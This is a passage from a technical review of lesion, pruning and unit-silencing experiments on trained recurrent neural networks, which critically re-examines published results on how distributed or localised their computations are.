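Both figures are consistent with the reported limit of 0.01. They are rough, because the network has to hold the older pulse through two gaps and because eigenvectors that aren't parallel would speed up the drift. But if the drift had been more than about 2.3 times faster, the error after a medium-length gap would have exceeded 0.01. By the same reasoning, ten times as much noise should produce a hundred times the squared error, until the network does no better than guessing. This decline has no threshold, as expected of a memory that depends on exact balance.

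A memory made of separate attractors should tolerate more disturbance to its weights. Rutishauser and Douglas (2009), in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks*, built one by hand and added noise to all its weights, with a standard deviation of 30% of each weight's value. The network kept its memory in all 100 trials, and at 60% it still failed in fewer than one trial in ten. They drew new noise ten times per time constant, so errors in opposite directions could cancel, which makes this weaker evidence that the network would tolerate permanent changes. Their equation for the stored state implies that, with the weights they used, permanently raising the units' self-excitation by more than about 15% makes activity grow without limit, and lowering it by as much erases the memory.

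### Cutting from the smallest weight upwards

In the AND experiment described earlier, Jarne and Laje cut the smallest weights of their 50-unit networks first. They measured performance by the Euclidean distance between the output and the target over a trial, averaged over the four input combinations. They explain the scale with a different task, in which a network repeats a pulse after a delay. In that task, a distance of 1 means that all the networks perform well, and 1.8 is the worst case, in which almost none can do the task.

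The distance stayed in the good range until 14% of the weights had been removed. By 20% it had passed 1.5, more than 60% of the way from good to worst. "Graceful" is a poor description of a plateau followed by a steep decline. Individual networks may have failed even more suddenly, since the published curve is an average over ten networks. The title of the journal version, *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2023), no longer includes "graceful".

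Jarne and Laje also cut only the positive weights up to a given percentile, or only the negative ones. The networks failed either way, with no apparent difference between the signs. Each unit in these networks has outgoing weights of both signs, so the test does not compare excitatory units with inhibitory ones.

In a further run they removed only the weights in a narrow band of sizes, such as those between the 13th and 14th percentiles, and kept all the smaller ones. Each band holds about 25 weights, or one for every two units, but the output deteriorated once the band was slightly above the 14th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with a computation that can lose any of its weights with little effect. They did not also remove 25 weights at random, which would have made the result easier to interpret.

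### Random cuts and lost strength

In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) compared several ways of cutting weights in the same networks. They trained 24 networks of 512 units, three on each of eight tasks that combine skills such as remembering a stimulus, estimating an interval and producing a sequence of responses. Each network had 261,632 recurrent weights. After cutting, they tested the networks without retraining and scored them on a scale where 1 is the intact network's accuracy and 0 is chance.

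A random cut of 10% left a score of 0.30, and one of 20% left 0.03. Cutting the smallest 20% cost nothing, and cutting the smallest half still left 0.72. Much of this gap may come from a difference in the total strength that the two methods remove. Let

$$s = \frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

A cut leaves a share $s$ of the sum of the squared weights. The matrix $sW$ is closer to the cut matrix than any other scaled copy of the original matrix $W$, so any cut amounts to scaling all the weights by $s$ and adding some scatter. Cutting a random 10% of the weights gives $s \approx 0.9$. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the 60% smallest in magnitude hold only 13% of the sum of squares, so cutting all of them gives $s = 0.87$. The following table sorts the cuts by $s$.

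| Cut | Squared weight removed, $1-s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 20% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Smallest 40% | 3.5% | 0.93 |
| Smallest 50% | 7% | 0.72 |
| Random 10% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Smallest 60% | 13% | 0.35 |
| Random 20% | 20% | 0.03 |
| Smallest 70% | 22% | 0.10 |

The random and smallest-first cuts fall on nearly the same curve, but this match depends on the assumed distribution of the weights. If the weights were spread evenly between two limits, the smallest half would hold 12.5% of the sum of squared weights, and random cuts would look more harmful than smallest-first cuts of equal strength.

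To test the role of connection strength, Senthil and Chaudhuri cut a random fraction $q$ of the weights and then multiplied the surviving weights by $1/(1-q)$, which restores the average strength of the connections. Over cuts from 10% to 80%, the corrected networks kept 65% of their accuracy on average. Without the correction they kept about 9%, which is chance level on these tasks. Most of the harm from random cutting therefore came from weaker feedback overall, not from the loss of particular connections. The steep drop in the uncorrected curve could be mistaken for evidence that the computation depended on a few weights.

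Similar corrections made smallest-first cuts worse. With 60% of the weights cut, the formula gives a factor of 1.15 for strengthening the remaining weights. Both corrections that Senthil and Chaudhuri used would overshoot this. One multiplied the remaining weights by the inverse of the surviving share, which is 2.5, and the other by the factor that restored the sum of absolute weights, which would be about 1.4 for a normal distribution.

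Their main interest was a rule called noise-prune, which injects noise into the activity of the intact network and records how the units fluctuate together. A positive connection between two units that fluctuate alike is probably redundant because other pathways already link them, so the rule gives it a low probability of surviving. The rule then divides each surviving weight by its survival probability, so that a few connections in a redundant group compensate for those removed. After a 60% cut, the networks scored 0.81, or 0.88 when a cap limited the growth of the weights to 3.7 times. Random cuts of the same size left the networks at chance, so the percentage of weights removed is a poor measure of how severe a lesion is.

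Lost strength can't explain the failures in Jarne and Laje's networks, because the smallest 14% of normally distributed weights would account for only about 0.15% of the sum of the squared weights. Several other differences from the larger networks might matter, but nobody has varied them one at a time. Jarne and Laje's networks have 50 units rather than 512, so the random effects of individual cuts average out less. Their update rule passes the old state on only through the weights, while each unit in the larger networks directly retains 90% of its state from one step to the next. The scores also differ, because a distance reflects every deviation in the output, whereas accuracy changes only when a deviation alters the chosen response.

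### Pruning as evidence of redundancy

Engineers prune networks to save memory and computing time. When a pruned network works well after retraining, that is only weak evidence that the removed weights did nothing, because retraining lets the remaining weights learn a different solution. *Investigating Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describes a tanh network that lost 90% of its recurrent weights and recovered after one further pass through the training data, but never recovered after losing all of them. A tenth of the recurrent weights is evidently enough for the task, but the original network may still have used the rest.

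Results on Mamba, a recurrent design for language models, also need careful interpretation because each element of its state has its own rate of decay and no direct connection to the other elements. In *SparseSSM*, Tuo and Wang (2025) zeroed half of the decay parameters in a model with 370 million parameters, without retraining. They chose parameters that had both a small stored value and little activity. They found no loss of accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tests, but they note that pruning these parameters inevitably makes the model worse at generating text.

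This lesion leaves the affected elements working, but with a standard rate of forgetting in place of the learned one. Mamba stores each decay rate as a logarithm, so a stored value of zero corresponds to a rate of 1. *PerfMamba* (2025) describes a more drastic operation, closer to silencing a unit than to cutting a weight, which removes an element and all its parameters if its measured activity is low.

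Random cuts do less harm in Mamba than in the 512-unit networks. According to *Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025), Mamba models still performed reasonably with up to 50% of their parameters masked at random, whereas Transformers, the more common design for language models, declined sharply beyond 30%. Mamba's recurrence has no matrix of unit-to-unit weights for a random cut to weaken, and the models also contain large feedforward parts, so this result does not show that the recurrence is more distributed.

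### Removing couplings between activity patterns

The cuts so far treat each weight separately. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, instead removed couplings between patterns of activity, using the Schur decomposition

$$W = QTQ^\top$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular patterns, and each can involve every unit. The diagonal of $T$ determines how each pattern grows, shrinks or rotates by itself, and the entries above the diagonal are one-way couplings between patterns. Dräger set groups of these couplings to zero, converted the result back into ordinary weights, and tested the network with its input and readout weights unchanged.

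Dräger grouped the patterns by the size of their eigenvalues, calling a pattern leading if its eigenvalue was at least 90% as large as the largest. In the copy task, a 72-unit network had to store eight symbols, each made of eight values of ±1, and then reproduce them without input. Chance performance is 0.5. Dräger trained three 64-unit networks for each of the other tasks and measured the share of the target's variance that the output missed, so a constant output can score 1.

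| Task and measure | Intact | Without couplings from other to leading patterns | Without couplings among the other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Three-bit flip-flop, error | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sine waves, error | 0.004 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Context-dependent integration, error | 0.010 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The copy network did not need the couplings among the other patterns, but producing sine waves required them. The effect of removing these couplings depended on the solution a network had learned as well as on the task. A second copy network had been trained under a constraint that excludes such couplings, and removing what little remained of them changed nothing. The cut in the first copy network was also small. Of its 72 patterns, 64 were leading, the same as the number of values it had to store, so the cut affected only the couplings among the other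 eight.

None of these cuts changes the eigenvalues of $W$, because they leave the diagonal of $T$ unchanged. Anyone who checked only the eigenvalues would have predicted no damage, which was badly wrong for the sine waves. The behaviour of a tanh network also depends on how strongly its units saturate, and on activity that spreads from one pattern to another before dying away.

Dräger warns that a harmless cut may have missed the few directions that the activity occupies in such simple tasks. The cuts also differed in size, which makes them harder to compare. In the sine task, removing the couplings into the leading patterns took out about half as much of the matrix as removing the couplings among the other patterns, but did nearly as much harm. A random change of equal size would have been a useful control.

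### Predicting the error

A stricter test is to predict which mistake a change in the weights will cause. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, did this with a 50-unit network that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on an earlier cue. They fitted a circuit of eight nodes to the network's activity, with two nodes each for context, colour, motion and choice. A matrix $Q$ maps each node to a pattern of activity across the 50 units. The circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the activity. Its motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, so colour doesn't affect the choice when the network has to judge motion.

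Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ of the circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ to the large network's weights, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the two nodes' patterns. The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from motion context to colour in this way, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as expected from the circuit. When they weakened the connection from the node for red to the node for rightward choices, the network chose right less often on colour trials.

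Random damage would rarely reveal such a mechanism. If each pattern is spread over all 50 units, changing a circuit connection by 1 requires changing each of the 2,500 weights by only about 0.02. Random noise of the same total size typically changes that connection by only 0.02, because the individual contributions mostly cancel. A network can therefore withstand random weight noise and still be very sensitive to a change of the same total size that is aligned with the circuit connection.

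The result is convincing because a general loss of performance wouldn't produce these particular errors. But it is specific to the network that supplied the patterns, and a lesion that isolates a mechanism in one network may miss it in another. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks on the task and found three clusters of circuits, all of which suppressed the irrelevant stimulus but some of which favoured one side. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a larger survey, covers 3,400 networks and notes that equally good solutions to one task can differ strikingly internally.

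### Damaging one component at a time

Designers build some networks from separate components. FRANK, the design in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, combines recurrent modules, a memory and a feedforward "reflex" pathway. Its developers zeroed a random share of the weights in one component and left the others intact, usually in ten trained networks per task. Removing 70% of the reflex weights had little effect on copying a sequence, where accuracy was still 97.1%, but reduced accuracy on keeping a running total to 10.3%.

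They also measured how much the outcome varied between random lesions of the same size, the measure that distinguished the local switch from the distributed one in the previous section. At 20% damage on a task of adding digits modulo 10, FRANK's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.071 over ten damage patterns, the highest of the eight designs. The next highest was 0.035. If one weight were vital, a lesion would either miss it and leave accuracy at 100% or hit it and reduce accuracy to the chance level of 10%, giving a standard deviation of 0.36, far above FRANK's.

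Even the difference between the designs is uncertain. With ten patterns each, a twofold ratio of standard deviations only just reaches the usual level of statistical significance, and this comparison picks out the most variable of eight designs. The lead authors work for the company that develops FRANK. When they repeated an earlier single-network analysis on more networks, several of its claims failed, including one that rested on FRANK being the most fragile design. They report this openly and acknowledge that they haven't tested a version with three identical components. That test would show whether the differences between tasks come from the components' designs. The measure is worth adopting, but the finding needs replication.

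### From weights to units

A weight lesion can show that changing the weights in a particular direction impairs a network, but many different arrangements of units can have the same sensitivity. If two patterns in a latent circuit each involved a single unit, changing the connection between them would alter one weight by 1. If each pattern were spread over 50 units, the same change would alter 2,500 weights by about 0.02 each, and the predicted error would be the same. The number of units involved has to be determined from the patterns themselves, which Langdon and Engel inferred from recorded activity before they changed any weights.

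Random cuts are even less informative about individual units. A 10% cut in one of Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks removes about 51 of each unit's 511 incoming weights, so every unit still takes part. To test how the other units function without a particular unit, an experimenter has to cut all 511 of its outgoing weights. Those make up only 0.2% of the matrix, and a random cut of the same size would almost certainly not select exactly those weights.

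## Silencing units in networks trained on one task

Silencing a unit removes all of its influence, so it can show how unevenly a computation is distributed across a network's units. Nobody can test every possible lesion, because 100 units form about $10^{30}$ combinations. Experimenters instead rank the units by a property that might indicate importance, such as their activity or how much training changed their weights. They then silence the units from highest-ranked to lowest, from lowest to highest, and in random order, and compare how performance degrades as more units are silenced.

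### Reading the gap between the curves

The two 100-unit switches described earlier respond differently to the order in which units are silenced. In the distributed switch, all three orders give the same curve. In the local switch, with units ranked by the strength of their connection onto themselves, falling order destroys the memory at the first step, while rising order leaves it intact until the last. Shuffled order, averaged over many shuffles, gives the straight line that made the local switch look robust. The wide gap between rising and falling order shows that the units contribute unequally to the memory, which the average hides.

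Overlapping curves are weaker evidence, because they show only that a unit's importance doesn't vary with the property used to rank it. If the experimenter ranks the units of the local switch by a property unrelated to the memory, the vital unit lands at a random place in the ranking, and over many such networks the curves for all three orders average out to the same straight line.

Researchers can also silence each unit by itself, which requires no ranking. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports this test on every hidden unit of a network that repeats words. Two units stood out, and silencing one of them raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both real and invented words. The test is good at finding such units but misses pairs that can substitute for each other, so some researchers use group lesions and Shapley values.

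### Ranking units by how much they changed in training

Kuroki and Isomura (2018), in *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population*, applied ranked silencing to four published models of the prefrontal cortex. All four had learned context-dependent integration, the task of judging colour or motion described earlier, and all chose correctly on more than 85% of trials. The models differ in their units and in how they learn:

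- HF has 100 tanh units and learns by Hessian-free optimisation, which takes the curvature of the error into account.
- pycog has 120 excitatory and 30 inhibitory units and learns by gradient descent.
- pyrl has 100 gated units and learns from rewards.
- rHebb has 200 tanh units and adjusts each connection according to the activity of the two units it joins and the reward that follows.

For each unit $i$, Kuroki and Isomura averaged the absolute change in its $N$ incoming recurrent weights:

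$$\bar c_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \left|W_{ij}^{\text{last}} - W_{ij}^{\text{init}}\right|$$

In all four models, a minority of units had changed much more than the rest. The skewness was 1.25 in HF, 1.01 in pycog, 1.29 in pyrl and 0.78 in rHebb, where a symmetric distribution would give 0. The paper calls this change "localized", which is a little strong, because if the values followed a gamma distribution, as skewed positive quantities often do, the top tenth of the units would account for only 18% to 24% of the total change. The final weights showed no common pattern, and HF was the only model in which a few units received significantly stronger connections than the others.

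The silencing experiment used 11 trained networks for each of HF and pycog and 20 for each of the other two, and silenced ten more units at every step. Kuroki and Isomura analysed accuracy with a two-way analysis of variance. Because every condition had the same number of networks, multiplying each $F$ statistic by its degrees of freedom gives the relative share of the variation that each factor explains.

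| Model | Number of units silenced | Order of silencing | Interaction of number and order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF | 27% | 40% | 8% | 26% |
| pycog | 30% | 39% | 12% | 20% |
| pyrl | 89% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 9% |
| rHebb | 56% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 42% |

In HF and pycog, performance depended more on which units were silenced than on how many, and silencing the units that training had changed most did the most harm. Kuroki and Isomura put pyrl in the same group because the order of silencing had a significant effect there too. But order explains under 1% of the variation in pyrl, hardly more than in rHebb, the model they treat as the exception. One possible reason is that training could alter only a tenth of pyrl's recurrent weights, ten per unit on average, so the ranking of units is based on few weights. Another is that performance may fall to chance too quickly for the orders to differ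 much.

For rHebb, the orders did not differ significantly when compared directly. Kuroki and Isomura interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the network could make up for the loss of its most-changed units. The table suggests a more modest reading, that the ranking failed to predict which units mattered. Accuracy still depended heavily on how many units were silent, so the network could not simply do without them.

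Kuroki and Isomura suggest that the failure arose because rHebb, unlike the other three models, cannot change its input weights. In those models, the units whose recurrent weights changed most also tended to have the largest changes in their input weights, so silencing them may have cut off much of the stimulus. The starting weights may also matter. HF's were very small (a standard deviation of 0.01), so the units that changed most almost certainly have the strongest incoming connections. rHebb's were ten times larger, so a large change is a poorer guide to a unit's total strength. The test also covered at most half of rHebb's 200 units, compared with nearly all of HF's 100.

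### Silencing by class

When units differ in kind, it makes more sense to compare classes of units than positions in a ranking. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, trained networks of 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units to produce an output that ramps up to a peak after either three or six seconds. There were two tasks. In one, a context input indicated the interval throughout the trial, and in the other, one of two brief cues indicated it. Both tasks required the same outputs, and 20 networks learned each task.

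The researchers sorted the units by comparing their activity on short and long trials. A scaling unit goes through the same sequence of activity in both, but at different speeds. An absolute unit is active at the same moments in both, and a stimulus-specific unit has unrelated activity in the two. More than half of the units were scaling units in the first task, and more than half were stimulus-specific in the second. To delete a unit, the researchers set its incoming and outgoing recurrent weights to zero. They repeated each deletion with ten random choices of units from the class.

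In the first task, deleting inhibitory scaling units did more harm than deleting units from any of the other five combinations of temporal class and sign (inhibitory or excitatory), and deleting a few was enough for a clear effect. Sign explained at least six times as much of the variation in the share of correctly timed trials as temporal class did, though the gap was smaller for the size of the output error. Inhibitory deletions did more harm partly because six units are 15% of the inhibitory population but less than 4% of the excitatory one, and because inhibitory weights started training four times as large. It is harder to explain by numbers why scaling units mattered most within the inhibitory population, although they may have had stronger connections than the other inhibitory units. Networks trained on the second task produced the same output, but no class of units in them was consistently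 more important than the others.

Deleting whole types of connection had more uneven effects. Connections among excitatory units make up 64% of all possible connections, but removing all of them reduced performance slightly in the first task and not significantly in the second. Removing the connections among inhibitory units, which make up only 4%, did much more damage. The largest errors came from removing the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units, which were also the densest and strongest. The activation function may explain why removing mutual excitation had so little effect. It is $\ln(1+e^x)$, up to a ceiling, and gives a unit an activity of 0.69 even when its input is zero, so inhibition alone can shape the activity.

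Silencing a group of units classed together by their activity can also cause a narrow deficit. *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* (Liu, Bayle and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-unit model of target detection. Silencing one cluster of 11 units impaired the model's responses only to targets that appeared on the side opposite the cue.

### Seventeen units out of 784

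*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme concentration. Its network has 784 units, one per image pixel, and receives handwritten digits in numerical order, starting from any digit and returning to 0 after 9. Training minimised the average size of each unit's total input, the sum of its pixel and its recurrent input. The pixel's contribution was fixed, so the network could reduce the total only by learning to send inhibition that cancels the next digit, which requires predicting it.

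Most units' total input was therefore close to zero by the end of a sequence. Ali and colleagues looked for units whose input stayed clearly above or below zero for at least one digit, reasoning that the network would have suppressed this input if it served no purpose. They found 16 or 17 such "prediction units", about 2% of the total, in each of ten networks.

An intact network uses less energy as the sequence goes on, because its predictions improve. With the prediction units silenced, energy use still fell at the second digit but not afterwards. This early drop apparently came from faster inhibition among the remaining units. The lesioned network's recurrent signal stayed close to the median of all the training images, which is the best available prediction when the network no longer tracks its position in the sequence. When Ali and colleagues silenced an equal number of randomly chosen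 other units as a control, energy use barely changed.

They repeated the experiment with colour photographs and 3,072 units. Those networks had an average of 1.8 prediction units, with a standard deviation of 0.42, which fits eight networks with two such units and two networks with one. The lesion again stopped energy use from falling over the sequence, and the control lesion again had little effect. Since lesioning one or two of the 3,072 units has this effect, tracking the sequence can reasonably be called a local computation in these networks, even though thousands of units take part in cancelling the image.

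### Units that feed the output directly

A silenced unit may be important to the recurrent computation, or it may simply have a large readout weight. For a single output $z$, silencing unit $j$ changes the output by

$$\Delta z = -W_{out,j}\,h_j + \sum_{i \neq j} W_{out,i}\,\Delta h_i$$

The first term is the unit's own lost contribution, and the second is the effect of its absence on the other units. If a unit has activity 0.8 and readout weight 0.5, silencing it immediately lowers the output by 0.4, even if no other unit receives input from it.

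In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 100 units to decide whether two moving patterns, separated by a delay, belonged to the same category. Half the units formed a module modelled on parietal cortex, which received the stimulus, and the other half formed a module modelled on prefrontal cortex, which produced the response. Forty-one of the 50 networks learned the task.

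In the prefrontal module, the experimenters ranked task-related units by how much a unit's response to the second pattern depended nonlinearly on the first, and split them in half. They then reduced the activity of one half or the other during the second pattern, in steps from no reduction to complete silence. Reducing the activity of the more nonlinear half did more harm at every level. The result was very similar when they left out the units that project directly to the response units, so stronger connections to the response units don't seem to explain the whole difference, although the more nonlinear units did tend to have them (average correlation 0.30). Average activity didn't differ between the halves.

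This control removes the first term of the equation. The more nonlinear units also had stronger connections within their module, so they may be important because they feed other units that drive the response. That would still be a role in the recurrent computation, though perhaps a less interesting one than comparing the two patterns.

The deletions in the timing networks don't separate the two terms. A deleted unit kept its readout weight, but without recurrent input it could no longer send the output any timing signal. The test described at the start separates them better, because it zeroes a unit's output to other recurrent units but keeps its output to the readout. The digit networks don't have this problem, because they have no readout and the score depends on every unit.

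In some recent designs, silencing a unit affects the output only through the readout. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained a state space model to pick the longest of three stimuli. A lesion study showed that elements of the model's state with high-frequency activity mattered less than the rest. As in Mamba, these elements are not connected to each other. Removing one therefore leaves the activity of the others unchanged, and the lesion measures only how much the later layers use that element.

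### Zero or a typical value

Setting a unit to zero removes the information it carries, but can also put the network in a state it never enters in normal operation. Suppose unit A stores a bit through a weight of 2 onto itself, as in the first example of a fixed point. Unit B has a constant activity of 0.9 and inhibits A with a weight of −1, while A has a bias of 0.9 that cancels this inhibition. Setting B to zero changes A's rule to $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + 0.9)$, which has a single fixed point near +0.99, so A can no longer store the bit. Holding B at its mean of 0.9 changes nothing. B carries no information about the bit, but its constant input keeps A able to store it.

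Researchers who study language models have examined this choice in more detail. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing activity with its mean or with a value from another input, because either keeps the model closer to its usual activity than zero does. Using the mean removes only what varies between inputs. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the drops in accuracy after setting units to zero and after setting them to their mean had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models whose average activity was close to zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, whose average activity often differs from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise treats zero as arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean values.

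Replacing a unit's activity with its mean also causes problems in a recurrent network. Unit A stays near +0.96 or −0.96, so if both bits are equally common its mean is 0, a value it only crosses when it flips. The averaging period matters too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each position in the text. If an experimenter did the same for each time step in a network that measures intervals, the silenced unit would still follow its average time course and provide a timing signal. A single mean over the whole trial would remove that signal.

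Researchers can also replace a unit's activity with a recording from another trial. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 0.1% of a language model's neurons, giving them the values they would take on an alternative input. These values are realistic, but they may push the rest of the network toward the wrong state. The distributed switch keeps its memory when almost a third of its units are silenced, but the memory flips when about a tenth are held at their values for the opposite bit.

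The choice of value affects the experiments above differently. Zero is a natural value for the units in pycog, which are often off anyway, but the units in the timing networks can never reach it. Kuroki and Isomura held silenced units in HF at a constant (their bias) and used zero in the other models, so their comparison between models mixes the two methods. In Ali and colleagues, setting the prediction units to zero was a larger disturbance than the control lesion, because they selected prediction units whose total input was far from zero and compared them with units whose total input was usually near it. Still, the network failed specifically to keep track of the sequence, which suggests that the prediction units do carry information about it. Holding them at their mean over all digits would test this directly.

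### Training the same network again

Networks that start from different random weights can reach the same accuracy and still respond differently to silencing. The last column of the table for Kuroki and Isomura's models shows roughly how much networks differ under the same order and amount of silencing. It ranges from 9% of the variation in pyrl to 42% in rHebb, but these figures also include chance variation in the shuffles and trials. Zhou, Rosen and colleagues found that blocking prefrontal feedback to the parietal module weakened the parietal decision signal in only 17 of their 41 networks. By contrast, the number of prediction units hardly varied between the networks trained on digits.

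In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) looked for this kind of variation in 20 networks of 100 units each. Each network learned to produce rhythms in four frequency bands, from 4–7 Hz to 30–50 Hz, and to switch between them after a brief input. Training could adjust each unit's time constant. The output was an unweighted average over all units, so no unit could gain importance through a larger readout weight.

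Many units took part in the slow rhythms, while a few units with short time constants dominated the fast ones. Silencing experiments supported a causal role for these fast units. The same network can thus perform one part of its task in a distributed way and another part locally. In every network, a largely separate population of units produced the slowest rhythm. Training runs differed in which units the other three rhythms shared and in how the network switched between a given pair of rhythms.

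Because the output is an average, units can also cancel one another. If 60 units oscillate together and 40 oscillate with equal strength in the opposite phase, the output's amplitude is a fifth of a single unit's. Silencing 20 of the 40 would double it, provided the other units' activity didn't change. A lesion that improves the output in this way doesn't show that the silenced units were inactive or irrelevant.

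The starting weights can also determine which units take which role. Lu and colleagues compared random starting weights with a start designed to give the elements of the state an orderly range of frequencies. Both versions learned the task about equally well. Training changed the parameters that control the state's dynamics by about 9% from the designed start and about 115% from random weights. With the designed start, the units were active in an orderly sequence both before and after training, but no such sequence appeared with random weights. A ranking by frequency is more likely to carry over between networks with the designed start, since their frequencies are largely in place before training.

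*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) points out that networks trained on the same neuroscience task often converge on effectively the same minimal solution, and that solutions which look different may share the same underlying dynamics. This is compatible with Dräger's evidence that different solutions to one task can safely lose different couplings, because networks with the same dynamics can assign those dynamics to units differently, as the local and distributed switches do.

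## Lesions that impair one ability and spare another

A lesion that lowers a network's score on one task may have disrupted the whole network, which would impair any task. It could do this by weakening the network's feedback or driving it into an unusual state. If the same damaged network still performs a second task well, the lesion can't have disrupted the network as a whole. A degradation curve for a single task can't show this, whatever its shape.

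A lesion that impairs one task and spares another does not by itself show that the tasks depend on different units, because the spared task may be easier. Suppose that in the distributed 100-unit switch with $g = 1.5$, task A requires a memory state above 1 and task B requires one above 0.5. Silencing 20 units lowers the state to 0.79, so the network fails A and passes B, even though both tasks use every unit equally.

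Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A more than task B and another impairs B more than A. Even this definition is too lenient, because the loss of a single resource shared by both tasks could satisfy it. Suppose a mild lesion lowers A from 100% to 80% and B from 100% to 95%, and a severe lesion lowers A to 70% and B to 40%. These scores fit the definition, but both tasks just get worse as the damage grows. To rule out a single shared resource, the score on A must be lower after the first lesion than after the second, and the score on B lower after the second than after the first. One resource can't produce that pattern if more of it never hurts, because the lesion that leaves more of it would then give scores at least as good on both tasks.

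### Networks trained on many tasks

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of which neuroscientists commonly give to animals. An extra input indicated which task to perform. Some tasks required a response towards a stimulus, others a response in the opposite direction ("anti" tasks), and others a comparison of two stimuli, with or without a delay between them. Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each task and grouped units with similar profiles into clusters. They then silenced one cluster at a time and tested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster served the anti tasks. Two others each served decisions about one of the network's two types of stimulus. Another took part in comparisons both with and without a delay. The clusters thus corresponded to steps that several tasks share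 rather than to individual tasks.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated why such lesions are selective. They trained a recurrent network of 128 units on 15 similar tasks. For each period of a trial, such as stimulus, memory and response, they measured each unit's variance and located the network's fixed points. A "dynamical motif", in their terms, is the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that does one job, such as a ring attractor. Tasks that shared a step tended to reuse the same motif.

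Six example lesions each set the output of a cluster of units to zero for whole trials. One of them impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In the intact network, a ring of fixed points holds the remembered direction in a part of the state that does not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into a part that does. After the lesion the ring hardly rotated, so little of the memory reached the output. During the stimulus period of the same task, the fixed points stayed roughly where they were in the intact network. Two other lesions form a double dissociation. One disrupted memory for a stimulus's category and the other disrupted memory for its exact direction or strength, and each left the other kind of memory largely intact.

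The change in the fixed points is better evidence than a score because it accounts for the particular deficit. Training did not reward separate groups of units, and any unit could connect to any other. But all six lesions come from one network. For the two memory lesions, Driscoll and colleagues also merged neighbouring clusters, because the cut-off between clusters was arbitrary.

How the units were chosen also makes some of the sparing unsurprising. Their activity cannot be negative, and a unit whose activity doesn't vary during a task is often close to zero throughout it, so silencing it changes little. The sparing isn't guaranteed, because a unit with constant but substantial activity can still matter, as unit B did in the earlier example, but it is still less informative than the deficit.

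Whether silencing reveals clusters depends heavily on the activation function. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Of the networks that learned the tasks, more than 80% of those with non-saturating activation functions formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with tanh cut off at zero, formed only two, the fewest the method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in their tanh networks, but as combinations of units rather than groups of units.

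The geometry explains how this can happen. To keep two computations from interfering, a network can use perpendicular patterns of activity. If no activity is negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, because the products of their activities cannot cancel. With tanh, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and both use both units. Silencing the first unit then removes half of each pattern and harms both tasks, while removing the pattern (1, 1) harms only one. A silencing experiment would make this pair of computations look inseparable. (The networks with the cut-off tanh don't quite fit, since their activity can't be negative either, so this is probably not the whole explanation.)

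*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* combines silencing with the reverse test in a network of 256 units that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The experimenters silenced each cluster of units in turn to test whether the network needed it. In separate runs, they kept only one cluster active and cut off its input from the rest to test whether it could do the task alone. A cluster's role in a task could differ considerably between two types of stimulus, even when the task was otherwise the same.

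### Twenty networks that make economic choices

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used rewards to train 20 recurrent networks on five tasks at once. Each network had 256 units, four fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory. In the standard task, a network chooses between two goods in different quantities. The risky task adds a probability of receiving each good, the bundles task offers combinations of goods, the ternary task offers three options, and the sequential task presents the offers one after the other. The researchers measured the share of trials that a network completed and the share of completed trials in which it chose the better offer.

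The most drastic lesion set every recurrent weight to zero. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still reflected the product of quantity and probability more closely than the sum. The input weights alone can therefore calculate value, but comparing values requires recurrent connections. The lost and spared abilities are not quite comparable, because the first is a behaviour and the second is information that an analyst can find in the activity.

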